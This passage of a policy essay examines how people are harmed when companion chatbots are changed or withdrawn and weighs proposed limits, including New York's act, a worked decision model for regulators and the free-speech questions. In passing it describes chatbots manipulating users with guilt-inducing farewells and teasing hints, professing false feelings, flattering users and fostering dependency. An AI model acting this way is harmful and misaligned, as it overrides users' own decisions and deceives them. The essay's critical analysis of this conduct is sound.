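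Such a study would also have to establish which teenagers had actually stopped using the chatbots. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people on Character.AI, reports anecdotal evidence that minors still got access by giving a false age. If the most attached teenagers were also the most determined to evade the ban, a survey of those who obeyed it would underestimate how hard it is to lose a companion.

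### Thirty disruptions compared

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of such events. It covers 30 cases from 19 platforms, from February 2023 to May 2026, in which a company changed or ended something that users relied on for companionship. In 11 cases the company withdrew a service, character or model entirely. Half of the 30 changes had a safety or regulatory motive, so the list includes many of the limits under debate.

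For 19 of the events, the researchers could measure the reaction in Reddit forums. They used software to look for signs of distress in 7.1 million posts and comments, from 90 days before each event to 14 days after it. They also tracked forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to account for changes in mood unrelated to companions.

On average, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10% when the disruption began, the odds of stress by 6% and the odds of suicidal expression by 11.5%. These are relative changes, so if 2% of posts had contained suicidal language beforehand, the share would have risen to about 2.2%. The estimate for suicidal language is uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 1% fall to a 25% rise.

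The type of disruption made more difference. Events that took away something people had used to sustain the relationship, such as a particular model or romantic role play, raised the odds of suicidal expression by 46% and of loneliness by 35% compared with other events. A company can therefore cause much of the distress of a closure even if it keeps the service running.

Practical help also seemed to matter. When a company offered none, the odds of loneliness rose 49% more than when it offered something such as a refund, an export of old chats or continued access to the old model. This gap shrank each day, and on that trend it would close after about ten days. Stress also declined gradually after the initial rise. The researchers found no clear decline in suicidal expression within the two weeks.

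These patterns are useful for planning but do not show how much harm a typical update causes. Do and colleagues included a change only if it cut off access completely or users had visibly objected, so they left out updates that nobody minded. Only eight of the 30 events came with practical help, and companies that provide it may also handle changes better in other ways. A forum can also become calmer because its most distressed members leave. The researchers found no clear difference for events that affected children or people with health problems, but they had too few such events to conclude that those groups cope as well as others.

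### Does dependence recede when people stop?

Studies of forced changes mostly cover the first days of loss. There is less evidence on whether people eventually become less dependent.

In one trial, Zhao and colleagues blocked AI assistants for two weeks. Two weeks after access returned, people who had abstained for longer reported using AI less than those who had stopped for only a day. Neither ChatGPT's own records, which about half of the participants shared, nor scores for problematic use showed a clear difference. People may have changed how they thought about their use more than the use itself, or the records may have covered too few people to show a modest change.

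The participants who had been using ChatGPT the longest had the largest fall in loneliness while they abstained, but daily hours of use made no difference. This is mildly encouraging for people with long-standing habits. However, few participants used a chatbot as a companion, so they may have found stopping easier than someone losing a chatbot partner would.

In the main analysis of their year-long survey, Zhang and colleagues recorded zero use for the 108 people who had stopped using chatbots. In a further check, they excluded these people. Neither analysis shows whether these people felt better after stopping or stopped because they already felt better.

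In *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025), teenagers describe deleting Character.AI and returning days or weeks later, often when they felt low. This could be a sign of dependence, or the app could really be comforting them. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) suggests that what helps depends on what people used the chatbot for. All four companion users who tried building relationships with other people reported that it helped, but none of the three who had been absorbed in role play did. Other activities with a story may suit role players better. Seven people are too few to base advice on, but the idea could be tested in a trial.

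Choosing to leave seems to make an ending easier. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found more signs of closure in forum posts about endings users started themselves than in posts about changes a company imposed. But people who choose to leave may also be less attached, or readier to stop, than people whose companion disappears. Some still feel a loss. One married father who deleted a role-play app because it was taking up too much of his life wrote that he felt empty.

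To find out whether dependence recedes, researchers would need to recruit attached users before a planned change, measure their sleep, mood, friendships and chatbot use, and contact them again after perhaps one, six and twelve months. They would also need to ask about other apps, because users who leave one app may have moved their companion to another. A company that plans a change in advance could make such a study possible.

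### Gentler ways to make a change

Do and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and co-authors in which people who knew that an immersive conversation with an AI was about to end felt less loss than people whose conversation ended suddenly. The benefit was greater for those who were more attached. The protests over GPT-4o's final retirement suggest that a warning may not be enough when a relationship has lasted years. A warning also gives users time to organise against the change, which may tempt companies to make it without notice.

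Character.AI lowered teenagers' time limit over a few weeks, which gave them time to adjust, but no study seems to have compared this with a sudden stop. Gradually reducing the warmth of a very affectionate companion chatbot might make it more engaging at first, because the trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests that attachment peaks at moderate warmth.

Some measures preserve more of a user's relationship with a chatbot when it changes or shuts down. When Inflection shifted its focus to business customers, it let users of its chatbot Pi download their conversations. The makers of Moxie, a robot for young children, released software meant to preserve its basic functions after the company's servers closed. Naito recommends short periods in which the old and new models are both available. These measures can also weaken a limit, since a user could load the exported conversations into an unrestricted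 chatbot and carry on.

Knox and colleagues list the lack of a natural endpoint among the potentially harmful traits of AI companions. Poonsiriwong and colleagues respond with prototypes, including a companion drawn as a cloud whose limited lifespan is clear from the start. At the end, it would help the user review social skills to practise with other people. Nobody seems to have tested whether this makes an ending easier. In New York, a tearful farewell from a chatbot to a minor could break the ban on emotional appeals, so the company might have to send the message in its own name.

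Offering to restore a companion can conflict with helping people accept its loss. De Freitas and colleagues found that users expected to mourn less if they could restore the old companion. But in the forum posts studied by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, people who thought a change was reversible became stuck in cycles of trying to fix the companion. These findings are compatible if the effect depends on whether users can actually restore the old version. A working restore button could spare people distress, while vague hints that the old version may return could prolong their distress.

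A company could apply the limit only to people who join later and leave existing users' companions as they are. Replika's partial restoration worked this way. New users lose less because they have not yet formed a bond. But the most attached users, who may include those at greatest risk, keep the product that regulators are worried about.

### A worked decision

A simple calculation shows why the case for a limit can differ between new and existing users. Suppose a regulator does not know whether a chatbot's affectionate manner is harmful but expects a good study to settle the question in a few years. The regulator can limit the behaviour now or wait for the result. The calculation uses six quantities, with all costs per user and in the same arbitrary units:

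- p is the probability that the behaviour is harmful.
- c is the yearly cost of the limit, such as lost comfort or enjoyment.
- h is the yearly harm if the behaviour is harmful.
- e is the share of that harm that the limit prevents.
- T is the number of years until the evidence arrives.
- u is the withdrawal cost, meaning the one-off distress and lost support when an attached user's chatbot changes.

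For a new user, limiting the behaviour now costs cT over the waiting period. If the behaviour is harmful, the user also suffers the harm that the limit fails to prevent, so the expected total is cT + p(1 − e)hT. If the regulator waits and the behaviour proves harmful, the user suffers the full harm for T years. By then the user is attached, so the limit also brings the withdrawal cost. The expected cost of waiting is therefore p(hT + u). Acting now is cheaper when:

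p > cT ÷ (ehT + u)

With invented values of c = 1, h = 4, e = 1, T = 2 and u = 3, the threshold is 2 ÷ 11, or about 18%, so the regulator should act if the probability of harm is higher than that.

For someone already attached, acting now also incurs the withdrawal cost immediately, whether or not the behaviour is harmful. The condition becomes:

p > (cT + u) ÷ (ehT + u)

With the same values, the threshold is 5 ÷ 11, or about 0.45. A regulator who put the probability of harm at 30% would therefore apply the limit for new users now and wait before changing existing companions. The table shows how changing one assumption affects the thresholds.

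| Assumption | Threshold for new users | Threshold for attached users |
|---|---|---|
| Values above | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| The limit prevents only half the harm (e = 0.5) | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| A gentler transition halves the withdrawal cost (u = 1.5) | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| The evidence takes five years (T = 5) | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| A mistaken limit stays in force for three extra years | 0.36 | 0.57 |

A gentler transition strengthens the case for changing existing companions now, but slightly weakens the case for limiting companions for new users, because changing those later would also be less painful. If the evidence takes longer to arrive, the thresholds for acting on the two groups move closer together, because the one-off pain of withdrawal matters less compared with many years of possible harm.

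The last row drops the assumption that a mistaken limit can be lifted immediately and without further loss. If the behaviour is harmless but repeal takes three extra years, users' losses rise by 3 and the threshold for new users doubles. A sunset clause that worked as intended would bring the threshold back towards 0.18. The row could also represent a company that has discarded the old model and needs three years to build something users like as much.

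The formulas also assume that the behaviour is either harmful or harmless for everyone, that the study gives a clear answer on time, and that a limit would be worth keeping if the study finds harm. They assume that all new users will become attached during the wait, which overstates the harm of waiting if many soon lose interest. Averages per user can also hide a small risk of death, which a regulator may be unwilling to accept in exchange for many people's enjoyment.

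No study has measured these quantities on a common scale. The loss to people already attached is especially uncertain, because most of the evidence on it comes from forum posts in the first weeks after a change. A regulator could still use the formulas to see which disagreements affect the decision. If two advisers put the probability of harm at 25% and 40%, with the original values both would apply the limit to new users and leave existing companions unchanged, so they would not need to settle that disagreement before acting.

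## Should limits be imposed on the present evidence, and on whom?

Supporters and opponents of limits disagree about values as well as facts. Better trials could eventually establish how often companion chatbots harm teenagers, but not whether a chatbot's manipulative plea is wrong when nobody measurably suffers from it, or how far a legislature may deprive some people of comfort to protect others.

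### Severe harm and the cost of waiting

State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, who introduced New York's act, argued that the longer the state waits, the more children are open to exploitation. The State Senate's announcement of the bill, *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots*, also quotes Attorney General Letitia James, who saw "overwhelming evidence" that chatbots expose too many children to inappropriate and dangerous content. Their precautionary argument is that a legislature should not spend years waiting for a conclusive study if a product may contribute to a child's death.

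James's evidence is about the content of chatbots' messages, but most of the act's twelve prohibitions are about a chatbot's manner. If chatbots have sent children sexual messages or suicide methods, that is a good reason to block such messages, but it does not show that "I enjoyed our chat" is dangerous.

Limits can also carry severe risks. About 30 students credited Replika with halting their suicidal thoughts, and New York's memory rule may stop a chatbot from following up on a teenager's suicidal message the next day. Precaution therefore supports some limits much better than others. For example, having a chatbot say a friendly goodbye instead of pleading with the user to stay seems very unlikely to put anyone's life at risk.

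### Do children need more protection than adults?

The National Alliance on Mental Illness, an advocacy organisation, supported the New York bill because most mental health conditions begin by young adulthood and because adolescents' brains and identities are still developing. It also said that some AI tools can help people who use them responsibly.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, makes the most detailed case against strict limits in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026). It accepts that children are worse than adults at judging long-term consequences, but argues that parents should decide what to restrict, since a feature that harms one child may help another. It proposes that companies give parents simple controls over time spent, rewards and even sycophantic language.

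Parents can only restrict what they know about, and in online forums they wrote far more about sexual content than about emotional reliance. ITIF also opposes making companies collect children's chat logs for parents, partly because some parents do not have their child's best interests in mind. The children of such parents cannot count on them to choose good settings. Parental controls are therefore useful alongside basic protections but a poor replacement for them.

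Immaturity is a weaker reason for imposing limits on older teenagers. According to ITIF, reasoning about consequences has largely matured by around 15 or 16, yet New York's act gives a 17-year-old the same protections as a 9-year-old.

### Manipulation without a measured injury

European consumer advocates want the law to recognise more kinds of harm. BEUC, the federation of Europe's consumer groups, and DIGILAW Clinique, a law clinic at SciencesPo, tested Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI. They found that Replika had strong guardrails but still fostered dependency. When a tester asked Replika to be his girlfriend, it accepted and wrote that it had thought about asking him the same thing.

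The EU's AI Act bans manipulative practices only where they involve "significant harm". The clinic and BEUC write that this condition often excludes psychological harm. They want the act to cover dependency and emotional manipulation without requiring physical injury.

A stronger position is that manipulation is wrong even if it causes no injury. For example, Dana has decided to go to bed when the chatbot hints at a secret. It has given Dana no reason to stay, and there may be no secret. The extra minutes may do no harm, but the company has used Dana's curiosity to override a decision that was Dana's to make.

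A ban on false pleas when a user says goodbye is easier to defend than a ban on every emotional appeal. Critics can reply that ordinary life is full of such appeals, since television episodes end on cliffhangers and friends ask each other to stay for one more drink. ITIF adds that one user may find "please" and "thank you" polite while another finds them sycophantic. These are good objections to the broader ban, but they are weaker against the narrower one, because a friend who asks someone to stay really does want company and a viewer expects a story to have suspense. ITIF also counts a companion that becomes "sad" when the user fails to log in among the negative uses of rewards, though it would leave the remedy to parental controls.

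### Professing feelings

The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeff Sebo argue in *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy* (2025) that an AI system should evoke emotional reactions that fit its capacities and moral status, or its lack of them. A design can go wrong by evoking too much feeling, too little, or the wrong kind. On this view, a companion chatbot that feels nothing should not make people feel guilty about going to sleep, whether or not the guilt harms them.

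Experts disagree about what would make an AI system conscious, so a law that made all chatbots deny having feelings might one day require some of them to say something false, and might teach people to disregard a system that deserved concern. A narrower rule would stop chatbots from professing feelings without making them deny having any. A ban on saying "I missed you" is easier to justify, because the claim is false whichever theory of consciousness is right.

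Schwitzgebel and Sebo also recognise a tension with users' autonomy. An adult may want a companion that pretends to love them and know that it is pretending, just as readers know that a novel is invented. A fair rule would therefore have to distinguish a performance the user asked for from a claim the user might believe.

### Weak evidence of harm

ITIF argues that research does not support claims of chatbot "addiction", and that comparisons with tobacco are misleading because every cigarette is harmful while chatbots differ widely. The trials support an important part of this argument, because a chatbot's manner made little difference to average mental health over a few weeks.

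But those trials did not recruit schoolchildren or people in crisis, so they cannot show that companions are safe for either group. The same gap weakens claims that companions benefit them. If chatbots differ as much as ITIF believes, that is a reason to regulate particular behaviours, which would leave the better products alone.

ITIF's defence of sycophancy is less convincing. ITIF cites a study in which people preferred sycophantic models even when the advice was bad, and concludes that users are likely to enjoy affirming language within safe systems, but people can enjoy advice that harms them. It also cites Anthropic's finding that only 9% of Claude's answers were sycophantic, but the rate was much higher in conversations about relationships, where flattery can do more damage.

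### Comfort, practice and adult choice

Limits could also take support away from people who have little of it. ITIF points out that chatbots are available at any hour, that more than half of rural America has a shortage of mental health professionals, and that some young people use chatbots to discuss sexuality or health problems they feel unable to raise at home. It also defends one-sided attachments in general, arguing that children have long bonded with characters such as Elmo from *Sesame Street* and may explore their own personalities by doing so.

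Chatbots can provide much of this support without the disputed features. New York's act still lets a chatbot respond directly when a 15-year-old writes about being lonely, and a chatbot can help a child without making the child feel guilty for leaving. Chatbots also differ from television characters such as Elmo because they can respond when a child tries to leave.

Social practice is harder to preserve under such limits. A shy 15-year-old might want to rehearse an apology to a friend by asking the chatbot to play that friend. New York's ban on presenting the chatbot as a human character seems to rule this out, even though the rehearsal might lead to a real conversation. A ban only on romantic role play would still allow it.

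The case against limits for adults rests more on freedom than on benefit. ITIF argues that people who may search the internet for legal or medical information should be free to ask a chatbot to summarise it, and the same reasoning applies to using a chatbot for company. An adult who knowingly chooses an affectionate companion has a strong claim to keep it, even if a researcher would recommend something else. That claim does not extend to tactics that work against the adult's own choices. In the farewell experiments, most of the people who kept talking after a manipulative reply repeated that they wanted to leave.

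### Age checks and less careful services

Rules that apply only to minors also burden adults, who may have to prove their age. Identity documents are accurate, but ITIF notes that they reveal a person's identity and that some adults have none. Estimating age from behaviour or a selfie is less intrusive but sometimes wrong. ITIF cites a success rate of 99.3% with 13-to-17-year-olds for one company, Yoti, but that figure does not measure how often the software mistakes adults for teenagers. If a service with nine million adult users mistook 5% of them for minors, 450,000 adults would have to provide further proof of age or accept the children's version.

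ITIF proposes that parents mark a device as a child's, so that apps could read the mark without collecting any other information. This protects privacy well, but it does not protect a child whose parents never set the mark or who borrows an adult's phone. A legislature can avoid age checks by applying a rule to everyone, as some states have done, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026).

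Users may also move to services with fewer protections. ITIF expects children to get round time limits by opening new accounts or borrowing a parent's, and some users of the closed Soulmate app tried to rebuild their companions elsewhere. Whether this defeats a limit depends on how many people move and how much worse the alternative is. If a limit halved the harm to people who stayed and doubled it for those who left, total harm would still fall as long as fewer than a third of users left. Nobody has measured either quantity for chatbots, but a mild limit probably drives away fewer people than a ban.

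### Tutors and ordinary assistants

The Business Council, New York's main employers' association, opposed an earlier version of the state's act in its memo *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*. That version would have banned first-person pronouns, so a shopping assistant could not have written "I found three options for you". The Council also objected that people could sue for punitive damages without showing a concrete injury. The signed act contains neither the pronoun ban nor the right to sue.

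Other objections still apply. A tutoring program that writes "I think you did a great job on that answer" may be offering a forbidden opinion, and a mental health app may not be allowed to open with "How are you feeling?" The Business Council adds that pupils from poorer families would lose most if companies withdrew tutoring tools, because they often cannot afford a private tutor.

Companies have an interest in narrow definitions. McQue (2026) reports in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* that technology companies are trying to write state rules that exempt some of their key products. But politicians who favour regulation have also objected to broad rules. StateScoop reports that Gavin Newsom vetoed California's AB 1064 in 2025 because its restrictions were so broad that they might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" for minors.

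Arizona's governor, Katie Hobbs, vetoed H.B. 2311 in June 2026, objecting that it was too weak, which sets her veto apart from California's, though the two are sometimes grouped together. She rejected the bill because it barred families from suing, limited their damages and restricted the state's power to act, according to the Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for H.B. 2311*. The bill would have required reasonable measures to stop chatbots from simulating emotional dependence with minors, but it capped civil penalties at $500,000 per operator, a small sum for a large AI company.

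Exempting general-purpose assistants would solve the tutor problem but create a bigger one, because many teenagers seek company from ChatGPT. MultiState notes that most state laws also exempt AI features inside video games, where a child might befriend a character. A better solution is to decide which chatbots each rule covers according to what it forbids. A ban on pleading with users to stay can safely cover every chatbot, since a shop's assistant, for example, doesn't need to do this, but a ban on expressing opinions would interfere with chatbots that teach or advise.

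### Is a chatbot's output protected speech?

In the United States, a court could strike down a limit even if the evidence for it were good. The First Amendment restrains governments, not private companies, so OpenAI can make its own chatbot less affectionate, but a state that orders the change may be restricting speech. When a law singles out speech for its content, judges usually require the state to have a compelling reason and to restrict no more speech than necessary. If chatbot output is not speech, a state can regulate it much as it regulates other products.

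In May 2025, the judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the federal case about Sewell Setzer's death, accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech. But the judge, Anne Conway, was "not prepared" to rule at that early stage that the chatbot's output counts as speech. *The Listener's First Amendment* (Dobson Santiago, 2026) explains that she also let product liability claims proceed without deciding that the app is a product. The case then settled, so no appeal court reviewed her decision, and other courts need not follow it.

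Several free-speech advocates think the court should have treated AI output as speech. FIRE, a civil liberties organisation, argued in a brief that the court had overlooked what its decision means for free speech. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, prefers treating AI output as speech to letting the government decide what an AI may produce.

Dobson Santiago reaches a similar result by arguing from the reader's rights. In 1965, the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive foreign political mail, although it was doubtful that the foreign governments sending it had rights themselves. Likewise, a person could have a right to read a chatbot's words even if the program has no rights. Dobson Santiago would not extend this protection to a product's functional design, but concedes that a chatbot's design and its words are often the same thing.

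That concession matters for New York's rules. A company could more easily attack a ban on flattery or professed emotion as censorship than a requirement to switch off stored memory or notifications, because the ban restricts what the chatbot may write, while the requirement looks like a change of design.

Legal protection would also probably defeat most injury claims by families unless they could meet the strict test for incitement to violence, according to AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*. Dobson Santiago expects less drastic consequences, because courts already apply ordinary rules about falsehood and fault to publishers. A Georgia judge applied similar rules in 2025 and ruled against a radio host who had sued over a false story by ChatGPT.

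No later ruling seems to have settled the question. It remains live in a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, in which a victim's widow disputes OpenAI's free-speech defence, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Nor does anyone seem to have challenged a companion chatbot law in court yet. Cases about social media give some idea of what to expect, and they point in different directions:

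- In December 2025, a federal judge blocked an Arkansas law against features that platforms know can be harmful, finding that it probably restricted too much protected speech (Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025)).
- In June 2026, a federal appeals court upheld Ohio's position on a law restricting minors' use of social media. Mike Masnick, who writes for the technology site Techdirt, criticises the court for relying on selected horror stories.
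- In November 2026, Google, Meta and TikTok sued over a California law that bars "psychologically exploitative" features for children aged 15 and under, as Smalley (2026), in *Social media giants sue California to overturn law shielding kids*, reports.

Weak evidence can lead a court to strike down a law. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court overturned California's ban on selling violent video games to children, partly because the studies supporting it showed correlation, not causation. Most research on minors and chatbots also shows only correlation.

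### Four policies and the beliefs behind them

A legislature could adopt any of the following policies alone or combine them. Each depends on a different belief about the facts.

| Policy | What would change | Belief that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure only | Everyone sees a notice that the chatbot is AI | People are hurt mainly because they misunderstand what they are talking to, and a notice corrects this |
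| Safer defaults that adults can change | Less affection and memory unless an adult asks for more | Many people never chose these features, and those who switch them on can judge their own interests |
| Bans on specific manipulative tactics | No guilt, pleading or teasing hints when anyone wants to leave | The tactics work against users' own wishes and give them little of value |
| Removal of relationship features for minors | No simulated friendship, romance or feelings for under-18s | The features harm minors more than they help, and few minors would move to something worse |

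The belief that disclosure protects users has little support, since many companion users already know they are talking to a program. ITIF expects people to click past such notices as they do cookie banners. Disclosure is easier to defend as a matter of honesty, and it costs little.

A disclosure rule still carries some legal risk. Three weeks after signing the chatbot act, Kathy Hochul vetoed a bill requiring AI platforms to warn of possible errors, partly because it would have covered artistic work that nobody expects to be factual (Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). NetChoice, a technology trade group, is suing New York over mental health warnings on social media, and a court has already blocked a similar measure in Colorado, according to Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*. A plain statement such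 as "This is an AI" should be easier to defend than a disputed claim about health.

Safer defaults respect adult choice best, but only if changing them takes some thought. TikTok's time limit barely reduced use because teenagers could get past it with a passcode. A chatbot's maker could instead put the option in a settings menu and delay any change until the next day, so that a user could not turn off the safer default during a tearful goodbye. This policy is weakest for people who are already dependent, because they may be the first to change the setting and the least able to judge whether they should.

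Bans on particular tactics require the fewest assumptions. Experiments have shown that manipulative farewells from chatbots delay people who are trying to leave, and anyone who thinks this is wrong in itself can support a ban without proof of lasting harm. The ban can protect adults without an age check, and regulators can test compliance fairly easily. But it would not stop a chatbot from endorsing a user's delusion, or a user from growing attached over months of kind, patient replies.

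Removing relationship features for minors needs the strongest evidence of any limit, but there is less evidence about minors than about any other group. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* reports that Meta and Character.AI have barred minors from their chatbots, though ITIF reports that Meta allows them with a parent's approval. There seems to be no published data on whether either change has left teenagers better off.

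Someone could still support removal by putting the burden of proof on companies, as regulators do with new medicines. James Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, takes a similar position when he says that nobody under 18 should use unsafe companion chatbots. The burden need not be the same at every age. A state could use the age brackets that California will require operating systems to provide, removing simulated friendship for children under 13 and banning only romance and manipulation for 16- and 17-year-olds.
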